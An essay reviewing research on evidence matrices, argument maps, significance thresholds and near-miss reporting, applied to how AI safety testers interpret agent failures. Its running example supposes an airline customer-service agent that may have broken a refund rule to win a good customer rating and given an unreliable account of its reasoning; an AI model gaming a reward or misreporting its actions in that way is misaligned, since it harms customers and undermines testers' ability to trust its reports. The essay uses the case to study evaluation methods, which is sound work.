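Analysts can neglect information that a method doesn't tell them to use. None of the eight ACH steps mentions base rates, and few of the ACH analysts used them, though they were essential to this task. Multiplying the probabilities of the man's twelve attributes without the base rates puts Acanda slightly ahead of Conda, at 36% to 33%. Acanda is the least likely answer, because only 5% of the population belongs to it.

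This looks like good evidence that people neglect what a format leaves out, but the table probably didn't cause the neglect. Sixteen of the 25 control analysts drew a matrix without prompting, and fourteen of those matrices had the same layout as an ACH matrix. The groups differed mainly in their training and instructions, so if the result applies to AI safety, it gives at least as much reason to worry about checklists and testing procedures as about tables.

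The ACH analysts didn't follow the procedure closely either. Only five relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as step 5 requires, while nineteen counted evidence on both sides. Counting both is arguably the better strategy, because it uses more of the information. But it means the experiment tested ACH as analysts practise it, which differs slightly from the method Heuer described.

After the task, participants filled in a questionnaire giving the probability of each tribe. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the control group. The average error per tribe was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, compared with 33 for random answers. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami analysed these answers in 2018, and Karvetski and Mandel describe the ACH group as less coherent and marginally less accurate. Neither difference was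 statistically significant, so the results support the claim that ACH didn't help more strongly than the claim that it did harm.

The questionnaire also produced the best result for ACH. Analysts rated how useful each attribute was for identifying the tribe, and their ratings had an average correlation with a mathematical measure of usefulness of 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the control group. Going through the evidence item by item seems to have directed the analysts' attention to the right items. But analysts with better ratings were more accurate about the tribes in the control group and hardly more accurate in the ACH group, so a format apparently can change what people notice without improving their conclusions.

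Simple arithmetic helped more than the matrix did. Rescaling each analyst's four probabilities so they added up to 100% reduced the average error by 35%. Averaging the rescaled answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%, although averaging random answers lowered their error by a similar amount.

### Evidence of doubtful quality

Real intelligence rarely comes with exact percentages, and the source may be lying. Martha Whitesmith tested the version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) that the UK Cabinet Office teaches, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. Karvetski and Mandel report that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people received evidence in this experiment. However, Whitesmith calculated that the experiment had only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized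 effect, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Karvetski and Mandel's own experiment was larger, with 227 Canadian graduates recruited online. In each of six cases, participants judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. They received a background check that called one of these "likely" or "highly likely", and statements from two informants with ratings for reliability and credibility. Before judging the cases, participants translated the words and ratings into probabilities, which let Karvetski and Mandel calculate what each person should have concluded from that person's own view of the evidence.

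In 65% of cases, participants agreed with that calculation about which hypothesis was more likely, with no significant difference between those who used ACH and those who didn't. The cases came in mirror-image pairs, with the gang member and the street artist swapped, so a perfectly consistent person would have swapped the two probabilities as well. On average, people using ACH were off by 22 percentage points and the control group by 18, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

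ACH users also gave too much weight to worthless evidence. If a participant thought an informant was no more reliable than a coin toss, the informant's statement should not have affected the ranking. But in the matrix, such statements shifted the scores about a third as much as evidence the participant considered certain, usually towards the hypothesis the informant had named. Such a table can make weak evidence look stronger than it is, because doubts about the evidence are easily lost once it becomes a number in a cell.

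The participants had only a short introduction to ACH, and most had presumably never used it. Trained analysts might do better, though the results after a half-day of training in the tribe experiment give little reason to expect it.

### Turning the table on its side

All of these experiments compared using a whole method with not using it, so they can't isolate the effect of the table. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) came much closer. The researchers randomly assigned 161 staff and students at a UK university to see the same information in one of three layouts: the standard ACH matrix, with hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows; the same matrix with rows and columns swapped; or a paragraph of text for each hypothesis. The researchers had already marked each item as consistent or inconsistent,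 so nobody had to learn ACH or fill in a table.

The main task had two hypotheses and twelve items of evidence. Hypothesis A had more evidence in its favour than B but also more against it. People who relied only on supporting evidence would therefore choose A, which the researchers counted as confirmation bias. People who relied on opposing evidence, or weighed both kinds, would choose B.

The totals and test statistics in the paper imply the following choices:

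| Layout | Chose A | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypotheses in columns (standard ACH matrix) | 34 of 55 | 62% |
| Hypotheses in rows | 20 of 51 | 39% |
| Text | 37 of 55 | 67% |

Turning the matrix on its side made a difference of 23 percentage points. Replacing the standard matrix with text made a difference of only three people. If tables in general narrowed people's view of the evidence, both of them should have done worse than text, and neither did. The result supports the idea that formats influence judgement, but the influence came from the layout of the table. (Experiments with students have also compared matrices with text and diagrams, and those belong to research on education.)

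Dhami and colleagues suggest that putting each hypothesis in its own row makes it easier to take in all the evidence about that hypothesis before moving on to the next. In the standard layout, readers who go along the rows have to keep a running tally for every hypothesis at once. Reading horizontally may also be more comfortable. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

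The layout made little difference to whether people revised their choice. In two further tasks, the researchers changed the credibility of the evidence so that a careful reader should switch from A to B. Among those who had first chosen A, between 75% and 78% switched in every group.

The main result warrants caution because it depends on one choice in one task, and the researchers didn't register their plan in advance. "Confirmation bias" also has a narrow meaning here, since participants had no favourite hypothesis before they saw the evidence. Someone who has spent a year arguing that a model seeks reward might read either table very differently.

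The second part of the study suggests that experience can matter more than layout. Dhami and colleagues gave the standard ACH matrix to 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Of these, 66% balanced both sides and only 19% relied solely on supporting evidence, compared with 62% of the students who used the same matrix. That gap is almost twice the gap between the two tables. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the two groups differed in many ways, including age and scores on a short reasoning test. AI safety researchers weigh evidence as part of their job, so they may resemble the analysts more than the students.

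Stromer-Galley and colleagues built a web application that drops the matrix but keeps other parts of ACH. It gives analysts more freedom and lets supporting evidence count in the ranking. Because it changes both the format and the scoring rule, comparing it with ACH wouldn't show how much the matrix matters.

### The case for ACH

Defenders of ACH can reply that an audit trail matters more than accuracy on a laboratory puzzle. Heuer recommends the method especially for controversial questions, where analysts need to show what they considered and how they reached their conclusion. If colleagues disagree, they can find the cell where their judgements differ and argue about that. Heuer thought essays made poor audit trails, because discussing the alternatives makes an essay longer and many writers fear that it weakens their argument. AI safety researchers have a similar problem when they explain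 a failure in a paragraph that mentions only their preferred explanation.

An audit trail is useful only if it leads to the conclusion, however. In the tribe experiment, nine of the 25 ACH analysts reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own revised matrix, and only one applied the rating scale consistently. There is also little evidence that the matrix improves group discussion. Dhami and colleagues describe a study of nine three-person student groups that all used a shared version of ACH. Confirmation bias persisted, especially in groups whose members started with similar beliefs, but the study had no comparison group working without ACH, so it is unclear whether ACH reduced or increased the bias.

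A stronger objection is that the task in the tribe experiment gave analysts all four hypotheses, all the relevant evidence and exact probabilities, which left them little to do in steps 1 and 2. Heuer considered it essential to think of hypotheses that others had missed. His example is India's nuclear tests of 1998, which US intelligence failed to predict because it saw no sign of preparations. He argues that an analyst using ACH would have considered that India might be hiding its preparations, and would have asked whether any signs should be visible in that case. Heuer is arguing with hindsight, but an experiment that supplies every hypothesis can't show whether ACH would have helped in such a case.

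Dhami, Belton and Mandel reply that real problems are harder in every respect, so a method that fails on an easy task is unlikely to succeed on a difficult one. This argument is persuasive about weighing evidence but less so about finding hypotheses, since a method could be bad at the first and still good at the second. The tribe experiment provides only slight evidence about finding hypotheses, because the instructions named all four tribes and, as one would expect, almost everyone in both groups listed them.

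### Choosing what to look for next

The claim in Heuer's chapter most relevant to the argument about leaderboards is that the matrix can guide later research. The matrix shows which few items a conclusion depends on, so analysts should be able to use it to decide what to check or collect next. In the airline example, the tester would probably rerun the test without a customer rating, because the result would help separate reward-seeking from the other two explanations.

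The experiments provide little evidence on this. In the tribe task, 18 of the 25 ACH analysts listed future observations that would bear on their conclusion. Of the 68 observations, 22 could support the conclusion, 19 could undermine it and 27 could do either. That is a reasonable balance for a method meant to prevent people from looking only for support. But the control group wasn't asked for such a list, so the matrix may have had no effect on the balance.

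An experiment with 191 law students came closer to testing how people choose questions. The students read about a suspect who seemed guilty and then chose which further evidence to collect. One group received ACH training, and the other received only information about cognitive bias. Dhami and colleagues (2024) report that both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

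When people could choose what to investigate, ACH training made no visible difference to the balance of their questions. But they could choose only between pieces of evidence about a single suspect, in a case that the researchers had written. Nobody in these experiments had to make a decision like that of a safety researcher choosing whether to study the airline agent's late refund at all or to spend the month raising its pass rate.

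## Experiments comparing tables, argument maps and text

Most participants in the ACH experiments weighed evidence alone. Researchers usually work with colleagues, and a shared record can also influence what they talk about. Education researchers have studied this since the 1990s, mostly by giving pairs of students the same problem and varying the note-taking software between pairs.

### Representational guidance

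In the 1990s a team at the University of Pittsburgh built Belvedere, a program in which school pupils drew diagrams of scientific arguments. The team intended the diagram to contain the argument. But when pupils shared a computer, they did much of their arguing aloud, about what to add to the diagram and what it meant. Daniel Suthers, who worked on the program, came to think of the diagram mainly as a prompt for conversation. Other teams were using tables or threaded discussions for the same purpose, and he wanted to know whether the choice of format mattered.

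Suthers, in *Empirical Studies of the Value of Conceptually Explicit Notations in Collaborative Learning*, attributes representational guidance to two mechanisms. First, a format limits what people can record. In a later version of Belvedere, pupils could enter data, hypotheses and links for or against, so a worry that two studies had defined a disease differently would have had no obvious place. Second, a format makes some things more salient, including gaps. An empty cell in a matrix shows that nobody has yet considered how a piece of evidence bears on a hypothesis, while a page of prose with the same omission can look complete.

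Working in a group may strengthen both effects. People usually discuss a change to a shared record before making it, so they are likely to discuss the kinds of changes the software allows. Later they can point to an entry instead of explaining the idea again.

Suthers predicted that pairs would talk about evidence most while filling in a matrix, less while drawing a graph and least while writing prose. A graph encourages people to connect each new box to something, but only a matrix shows every possible connection.

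### Thirty pairs and an unsolved disease

Suthers and Hundhausen (2001), in *Learning by Constructing Collaborative Representations*, tested this prediction on 30 pairs of science students at the University of Hawai‘i. The students investigated a question medicine hadn't answered, which was why so many people on Guam had developed a disease with symptoms of both Parkinson's and dementia. They read 15 pages of information and could not turn back, so they had to rely on their notes.

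The researchers randomly assigned each pair one of three tools. Text users had a simple word processor. Graph users drew boxes for data and hypotheses and joined them with links marked plus, minus or question mark. Matrix users had a table laid out like an ACH matrix, but without the scoring rule, and put one of the same three marks in each cell.

Suthers and Hundhausen filmed the sessions, split everything the students said or did into single ideas, and sorted the ideas by topic. Two coders, working independently on a fifth of the transcripts, agreed on 89% of the topics. *The Effects of Representation on Students' Elaborations in Collaborative Inquiry* (Suthers and Hundhausen, 2002) reports a later analysis of the same sessions, which counted what the pairs wrote down and the entries they returned to on later pages.

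| Average per pair | Matrix | Graph | Text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-task talk and actions about how evidence bears on hypotheses | 27.3% | 15.1% | 9.6% |
| The same, counting speech only | 18.1% | 11.3% | 7.3% |
| Items of data recorded | 14.8 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Hypotheses recorded | 5.3 | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| Relations between data and hypotheses recorded | 47.5 | 9.2 | 15.0 |
| Share of the 22 reference relations recorded | 63% | 25% | 31% |
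| Recorded data and hypotheses revisited | 61.6% | 71.9% | 39.3% |
| Recorded relations revisited | 14.8% | 2.1% | 5.0% |

The 27.3% figure slightly overstates the matrix's advantage, because every click on a cell counts as an action about evidence. But matrix users also spent two and a half times as large a share of their conversation on evidence as text users did. On this measure, the matrix differed significantly from both other tools, but the graph and text did not differ significantly from each other. The hypotheses in this matrix were possible causes of a disease, so the result counts against the view that tables as such distract people from causes.

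Nearly every pair of students, whichever tool they used, recorded all 15 items of data that Suthers and Hundhausen thought a scientist would pick out. Pairs using different tools differed in what they did with the data.

Matrix users recorded an average of 47 relations, more than twice the 22 in the researchers' reference set. Judging from the averages, about 14 of the 47 were in that set, compared with roughly five or six out of nine for graph users and seven out of 15 for text users. The matrix therefore helped students find relevant connections, but it also led them to record many doubtful ones. When matrix users returned to a relation, they changed its mark nearly half the time, and the videos show some pairs changing the same cell several times. Some pairs filled in their cells late in the session, working down the columns with little discussion.

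Suthers and Hundhausen think the empty cells pushed students to invent relations between things that had little to do with each other. They also offer a more mundane explanation for the changes. In the matrix software, changing a relation took the same click as creating one, while in the graph software users had to open a separate editor or delete the link and redraw it. Readers could easily mistake the effect of this interface detail for an effect of tables in general.

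Text users recorded the most hypotheses, significantly more than graph users. This matters for research on failures, where the right explanation may be one nobody has thought of yet. A matrix is good at getting people to check the explanations already in its columns, but prose may leave them freer to add new ones. The extra hypotheses were not necessarily good, though, and text users seem to have made little use of their notes on them, since 46% of the hypotheses in their final essays were not among those they had recorded.

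### What the students learned

After the session each student took a multiple-choice test, and each pair wrote an essay on the causes of the disease. Average test scores were 69% for matrix and graph users and 68% for text users. Essay scores depended on how strong the cited evidence was and how hard it was to infer. They averaged 79 out of 173 with the matrix, 68 with the graph and 60 with text. None of these differences was statistically significant.

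The essay result is inconclusive. The gap between matrix and text is about half a standard deviation, and with roughly ten pairs per tool, an experiment would miss a real difference of that size about four times in five. Suthers and Hundhausen attribute the result to lack of time, as the students had spent less than an hour with the software. More time might have helped, but the almost identical test scores are no evidence that it would have.

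The follow-up analysis also traced which recorded items reappeared in the essays. Graph users reused 55% of the items they had recorded, text users 49% and matrix users 36%. The difference between graph and matrix users was significant. Suthers and Hundhausen suggest that graph users thought harder about links because they had to decide which ones were worth drawing.

The percentages are a poor guide to how much the notes helped, though. Essays contained 10 or 11 relations on average with either tool. A typical matrix pair had recorded 47 relations, so it could have carried over only 24% of them even if every relation in its essay had come from the matrix. The actual average was 21%. Graph pairs had recorded nine relations and could have used them all, but carried over 36%. These averages don't show what individual pairs did, but they are consistent with matrix users relying on their notes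 at least as much as graph users did.

*An Empirical Study of the Effects of Representational Guidance on Collaborative Learning*, a journal article by Suthers and Hundhausen (2003), also reports this experiment with the same 30 pairs, so the three publications do not count as three separate confirmations.

### Other formats and other students

Suthers later ran a version of the Guam problem in which partners worked online and saw each other's changes only after taking a break to play Tetris. The researchers split the clues so that each student's own pages favoured a wrong explanation. To find the best one, the partners had to combine their evidence and work out that people were eating bats that had fed on poisonous seeds. One group used an ordinary threaded discussion, another used a graph with room for notes, and a third used both a discussion and a graph, but no group used a matrix.

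Students with a graph stated hypotheses earlier and discussed them more, and those with only the graph considered the most hypotheses. In the face-to-face experiment, by contrast, text users recorded the most, so the number of hypotheses probably depends on more than the format. Few students in any group worked out the role of the bats. Pairs using only the graph were more likely to agree with each other but no more likely to be right. In a research field, such agreement could do harm if people took it as a sign of accuracy.

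People in the threaded discussion shared more information, partly because they tended to paste in whole articles and leave the discussion until the end. The same could happen in evaluations of AI agents if testers publish thousands of transcripts next to a score and nobody sets aside time to read them.

In *Effects of representational guidance on domain specific reasoning in CSCL* (2005), Dutch researchers tested tools for computer-supported collaborative learning (CSCL) in history lessons. Sixty-five pairs of pupils studied sources and wrote an essay together, communicating only by chat. Each pair had an argument diagram, a list of arguments, a matrix or no extra tool. Matrix users talked more about historical change, and diagram users paid more attention to the balance of their arguments. The essays and test scores did not differ between the groups.

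Janssen, Erkens and colleagues (2008) note in *Effects of representational guidance during computer-supported collaborative learning* that, in that experiment, the pairs without a tool showed more historical reasoning in their discussions than the others. Perhaps the pairs with a tool did some of their reasoning in it, and so had less need to spell it out in the chat. If so, counting what people say to each other can underestimate as well as overestimate how much a format helps them.

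Janssen and colleagues' own experiment found the opposite pattern to the one in Hawai‘i. They asked 124 pupils whether the Romans had persecuted Christians as severely as the Church later maintained. Groups that laid out the debate in a graphical tool supported the claims in their essays better than groups that used plain lists, and did better on a knowledge test. But the two sets of groups hardly differed in how they worked together online. If a format helps people learn by changing what they discuss, one would expect discussion and learning to change together, but they didn't in either experiment.

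The result is also weaker than one would expect from the number of pupils. Janssen and colleagues assigned whole classes to a tool, three to the graph and two to the lists, so differences between the classes could explain part of it. The graphical tool also separated supporting evidence from refutations and moved each side of the debate closer to a flag as its case grew stronger. A side moved two steps forward for an argument, one step forward for a piece of support and one step back for a refutation. The format with the better results therefore also showed a running score and the reasons for it.

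Suthers summarises an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues that compared argument maps with tables of pros and cons. Groups argued better and wrote better essays with the maps, but the advantage did not carry over to what students could do individually. This doesn't contradict the results for the matrix, because a pro-and-con table has no column for rival hypotheses. It does suggest that tables differ too much to be judged as a single category.

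### Separating the map from the teaching

Students usually encounter argument maps as part of a course. If they reason better after a semester of mapping, the cause could be the maps, the extra practice or the teacher's feedback. To isolate the effect of the maps, researchers would need a comparison group that did the same exercises in prose and received as much feedback.

In a classroom study by Toth, Suthers and Lesgold, four ninth-grade classes at US military schools in Germany spent about two weeks on each of three science problems. Some wrote their notes in Belvedere and others in Microsoft Word. Some also received a list of criteria for good work, such as listing the data against each hypothesis as well as the data for it. Suthers reports that pupils who had both Belvedere and the criteria recorded the most relations between evidence and hypotheses. Most of their lead came from evidence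 that contradicted a hypothesis.

Pupils seem to have benefited from being told to look for contrary evidence and having an obvious place to put it. But with only one class for each of the four combinations, one good teacher or one lively class could have produced the result. The result does fit the experiment with UK intelligence analysts, in which training and instructions appeared to matter more than whether someone drew a table.

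Barstow, Fazio and colleagues ran a trial in a setting closer to research. They randomly assigned two groups of undergraduates in psychology research methods courses to plan a paper with or without a simple argument diagram. Students with the diagram were more likely to argue for a suitably risky hypothesis, and wrote more about whether the studies they cited were relevant and valid. Some of these gains seemed to persist in a second paper, for which the diagram was optional. The trial is better evidence for maps than any change in conversation, because it measured which hypothesis students chose to defend. But it compared the diagram only with no support, so a written checklist that raised the same points might have worked as well.

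### The failed test as an argument map

The late refund from the airline test shows how the choice between a matrix and a map could affect a safety researcher. The tester had three explanations and five items of evidence, plus an engineer's report that repeated one of them. As an outline, with each reason or objection below the claim it bears on, a map of the same material might look like this:

- The agent misread the 24-hour limit as 48 hours.
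  - Objection: its written reasoning gives the limit as 24 hours.
    - This assumes that the reasoning is accurate in what it does mention.
  - Objection: it refused the same refund in three other runs.
    - This assumes that it would misread the rule every time.
- The agent broke the rule to get a good rating.
  - Objection: its reasoning never mentions the rating.
    - This assumes that the reasoning is complete.
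  - Objection: it refused the same refund in three other runs.
    - This assumes that it would seek a good rating every time.
- The booking system showed the agent the wrong time.
  - Reason: the agent later said that the booking was 20 hours old.
    - This assumes that its later account is honest.
  - Objection: an engineer reports that the system works.
    - The report rests on ten replays that showed the correct time.
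    - Reply: the fault may come and go.

The engineer's report and the replays are on the same branch of the map, so the tester is less likely to count them twice than when using the matrix.

The map can also include the assumptions behind each judgement. In the weighted matrix, the tester discounted the agent's silence about the rating but not its statement of the 24-hour limit, though both come from the same written reasoning. The map shows that the two judgements rest on different assumptions. A tester can also use it to decide what to do next. For example, a tester who doubts that misreadings are stable could run the same request 20 more times.

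One advantage of the matrix is that it makes the tester consider every item against every explanation. On the map, the agent's claim that the booking was 20 hours old appears only as support for a faulty system. In the matrix, it also counts against both other explanations. Someone looking at the map can't tell whether the tester considered those links and rejected them or never thought of them, whereas a matrix would show an empty cell for any link the tester hadn't considered.

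Suthers and Hundhausen similarly suggest using a graph to collect evidence and then a matrix to check for missing connections, and a later version of Belvedere let users switch between the two. People may switch between formats without being told to. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people causal graphs, plain explanations and short stories about the same causes, and let them use whichever they liked. Participants usually began with the graph, which gave them an overall structure. They turned to the text when they were unsure which way a cause ran or came across an unfamiliar mechanism, and then checked their answers against the other material.

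### Discourse graphs in research laboratories

In these experiments, students solve problems that a researcher has chosen for them. The closest thing to evidence from working research comes from scientists who keep their notes as discourse graphs. A discourse graph is a network of short notes, each labelled as a question, a claim or a piece of evidence, with links showing which evidence supports or opposes which claim.

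Chan, Akamatsu and colleagues built an extension that adds discourse graphs to a note-taking program, and followed its users for two and a half years (*Steps Towards an Infrastructure for Scholarly Synthesis*, 2024). They dealt directly with 48 researchers. A doctoral student in Shanghai used the graph to work out how his project on throat cancer fitted into earlier research. Matthew Akamatsu, who runs a cell biology laboratory at the University of Washington, had been choosing values for his computer simulations partly from memory. The graph showed him which values other scientists had already established, so he could stop running simulations to explore them.

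Akamatsu then extended the graph to his laboratory's own experiments. Members post hypotheses, results and "issues", which are requests for experiments that nobody has done yet. He describes a three-hour session with a doctoral student who had resisted converting his results into separate notes. As they arranged the notes into an argument, the student realised that he had confused some parts, forgotten others and duplicated a few.

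The list of issues is directly relevant to whether a record can influence what people study. *Enabling Self-Organized Team Science with Lab Discourse Graphs* (Akamatsu and Chan, 2025) describes an undergraduate who picked an analysis from the list, contacted a colleague who had bookmarked it, and finished the work before Akamatsu knew about it. Without the list, the student might have waited for an assignment or found the same task by asking around. But the student did choose a research task from a written record of what was missing, which participants in the classroom experiments could not do.

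This evidence is limited. Chan and colleagues estimate that their extension had about 30 daily users, most of them presumably people who already enjoyed organising their notes. Of the 41 people who answered a survey, nine were not using it. There was no comparison group, and the benefits are mostly self-reported. One of the developers also heads the most successful laboratory.

The laboratory also had a head who wanted people to work this way. In *Discourse Graphs and the Future of Science*, Kalil, Miyazono and Akamatsu discuss what might stop other scientists from joining in. Akamatsu names career incentives, because universities reward articles and the first team to publish. If he is right, a better format will do little to get near misses in AI safety recorded as long as nobody gets credit for recording them.

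AI researchers have begun to propose similar records. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends graphs of claims for research on the inner workings of AI models, so that readers can see which earlier results a conclusion depends on. It recommends them as an aid to discussion that can't replace written arguments, because the reasons for a claim are often too complex to fit in a graph. *SciForge* (2026) presents software that turns an AI agent's research session into an evidence graph. In one example, the graph exposed a made-up reference to a protein database that a reader could easily have missed in the long transcript. This use is promising, but the developers picked the example. The graph had 32 notes and only 21 links, so it must have had at least 11 unconnected pieces, and a reader would still have had to work out how they fitted together.

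Argument maps can turn into rankings too. Chan and colleagues tried a feature that calculates a claim's "robustness" from the number of notes supporting it and lets users sort their claims by that score. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* also suggests giving claims validity scores. Anyone who sorts claims by such a score has a leaderboard and an incentive to add supporting notes.

### Empty cells on a leaderboard

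The Guam experiment shows that an evidence table can increase attention to causes, at least for an hour. Criticism of leaderboards therefore has to be based on what their columns contain, which is usually benchmarks rather than possible causes.

Empty cells may well influence AI developers too, although none of these experiments tested that. An empty cell on a leaderboard would encourage someone to run that model on that benchmark. If the table also had a column for the first mistake in each model's failed runs, the gaps would encourage people to read transcripts. Some would probably fill in that column as some students did theirs, working down it at the end of the day without much discussion.

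## Experiments on pass/fail labels, near misses and documentation

Statistical significance is a pass/fail label that researchers already use. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, a result is "significant" when p is below 0.05, although the evidence doesn't change abruptly at that point. How researchers treat results on either side of 0.05 gives some idea of how safety researchers might treat models on either side of a pass mark.

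### Either side of 0.05

Suppose 60% of patients recover on drug A and 50% on drug B. With 200 patients on each drug, p is about 0.04, and with 100 on each it is about 0.16. Drug A did better by the same margin in both trials, but only the larger trial's result is significant.

In *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, McShane and Gal (2016) surveyed researchers in fields including medicine, epidemiology, psychology and economics. A substantial majority disregarded or underweighted evidence that fell short of statistical significance. Their answers depended on the p-value even when the question asked only for a description of the data, which is like denying that more patients recovered on one drug than another because the difference was not significant. Undergraduates without statistical training made these errors less often, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *A weapon of math destruction*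 (2017), a post on a linguistics blog. Researchers therefore seem to pick up the habit when they learn significance testing. In *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence*, McShane and Gal (2017) found the same habit among professional statisticians.

A high p-value means that chance could easily have produced the difference, so a researcher might reasonably decline to predict which drug will do better next time. But it doesn't justify misdescribing what happened to the patients in the trial.

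The habit weakened but did not disappear when McShane and Gal asked researchers to make a decision based on the evidence, especially one that would affect them personally. A safety researcher might likewise accept "criterion met" when skimming an agent's model card but look more closely before giving that agent access to her bank account.

One proposed remedy is to report a confidence interval, a range of effect sizes compatible with the data. For *Confidence intervals permit, but do not guarantee, better inference than statistical significance*, Coulson, Healey and colleagues (2010) emailed researchers who had recently published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine, and got 330 usable replies. Each respondent read about two invented trials of an insomnia treatment. The treatment did better in both, but only one result was statistically significant (p = 0.02 and p = 0.22).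 Some respondents were shown the results as significance tests and others as confidence intervals.

The two trials don't conflict. Chance could easily produce the gap between their results (p = 0.55), and together they give stronger evidence for the treatment than either does alone (p = 0.008). On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant that the trials clearly agreed, the average rating was 4.5 with intervals and 4.1 with significance tests, a small difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only 9% of the authors gave a 6 or 7 to both the agreement between the trials and the evidence that the treatment worked.

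The authors' written comments varied much more. Of those who saw intervals, 44% mentioned significance, though the email hadn't. Among the authors whose comments Coulson and colleagues could classify, 33 of the 55 who mentioned significance said that the trials differed, compared with three of the 57 who didn't mention it. A second survey, of 50 Australian psychologists, showed a similar split.

These comparisons don't show that thinking about significance caused the mistake, because people with a weaker grasp of statistics may be more likely to rely on significance. The 1-to-7 ratings in the first survey were only weakly related to whether an author mentioned it. Still, medical researchers did no better than the others, even though medical journals have routinely printed confidence intervals since the mid-1980s. If developers replaced "criterion met" with a pass rate and an interval, many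 readers might only check whether the interval was entirely above 90%.

How the interval is drawn on a chart can matter more. In *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?*, Helske, Helske and colleagues (2020) showed 113 researchers invented results and asked how confident they were that a drug increased body weight. Every participant saw four formats: text with a p-value, an ordinary interval drawn as a bar with sharp ends, a bar whose colour fades beyond the 95% limits, and a shape that also tapers towards its ends.

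As p went from 0.04 to 0.06, estimated confidence fell by 29 points out of 100 with the ordinary bar and by about 15 with the fading and tapering versions. The drop with text was in between, so replacing text with the ordinary bar made it larger. The drop was largest among the 21 participants who worked in statistics or machine learning, the fields closest to AI safety.

In a second experiment, 37 researchers compared a treatment group with a control group, and none of the charts produced a clear drop. The sample may have been too small to show one. Helske and colleagues also suggest that people may react more sharply when they compare a result with a fixed value, such as zero, than when they compare two estimates. If so, a 90% criterion on a model card would encourage all-or-nothing reading more than a leaderboard that shows two models' scores side by side.

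Many participants came from networks of researchers who already opposed rigid thresholds, so the drop may be larger among researchers in general. But researchers learn the 0.05 threshold as students and need to get below it to publish in many journals, so readers may find it easier to ignore a pass mark that a developer chose last year.

### Near misses that look like successes

If readers look mainly at whether a result passed or failed, they can easily overlook near misses, which count as passes. People who learn about a near miss sometimes become less careful, so reporting near misses separately may not solve the problem.

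In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure. In another experiment, everyone saw the same failure data, but only some also read a paragraph about near misses. Those who did felt safer and were more likely to choose the risky option.

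The same pattern appears with natural hazards. In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied decisions about flood insurance and evacuation and found that people who had come through a near miss took fewer precautions. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that this was true of professional risk experts as well as the general public.

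In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimate the danger and take more risk, while seeing it as a disaster that almost happened encourages precautions. They found this pattern with hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling.

A tester could describe the airline agent's skipped lookup in either way:

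- "The agent cancelled the booking without checking the date. The booking was eligible for a refund."
- "The agent would have refunded any customer who lied about the date. This customer happened to be telling the truth."

Both descriptions are accurate, and each would count as one near miss in a table. Judging by the hurricane and drilling experiments, the second is more likely to make a reader want to fix the agent. Readers who see only a near-miss rate have to interpret it themselves, and AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, concludes that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming.

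Evidence from a real evacuation is less discouraging. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. The first, Bertha, missed South Carolina and hit North Carolina. Dow and Cutter found no "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran approached later that season. But a storm that changes course is only one kind of near miss, and people who have watched their neighbours lose their homes may well see it as a disaster that almost happened.

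Finding a near miss somewhat reassuring can also be rational. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a skipped lookup leads to a wrong refund 1% of the time or 20% of the time. In 100 runs, the agent skips the lookup ten times, and all ten of those runs end correctly. The chance of ten correct endings is 90% (0.99¹⁰) if the lower figure is right and 11% (0.8¹⁰) if the higher one is. The tester should now be 89% confident in the lower figure, which reduces the estimated chance of a wrong refund after a skipped lookup from 10.5% to 3%.

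But the tester has also learned how often the agent skips the lookup. If she had assumed 1% of runs and now estimates 10%, her estimate of wrong refunds rises from about 0.1% of all runs to 0.3%. The ten harmless skips are evidence that each skipped lookup is less dangerous than she thought, but that the agent as a whole is more dangerous. A reader who notices only that nothing went wrong will miss the increase in overall risk. In Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, people seem to have felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, so rational updating probably doesn't explain most of the effect.

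### What airlines do with their near misses

Commercial aviation allows a test outside the laboratory because airlines record many near misses. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, studied US carriers when accidents had become too rare to provide many lessons.

The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) reports that airlines improved their safety after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but after near misses only where there were obvious signs of major risk. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), airlines paid attention to events such as fires on board and ice on the wings, which had caused accidents before. They looked less closely at events that had not yet caused one, such as a plane rolling on the runway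 when it should have been stationary.

This suggests that adding a column for near misses may not be enough. The airlines had the records, and Peter Madsen told the newspaper that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry. Yet they seem to have divided near misses into serious and harmless, and learned mainly from the serious ones, so a second pass/fail judgement may have replaced the first.

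The airlines may have had good reasons. Fires and ice have killed people, so near misses involving them are probably more dangerous on average, and an airline can't investigate everything with equal care. Regulators may also have required changes after accidents but not after minor incidents, so the difference may partly reflect enforcement. Showing that the airlines were making a mistake would require knowing how often the events they treated as harmless later led to accidents. Madsen said only that some near misses "might be slipping through the cracks".

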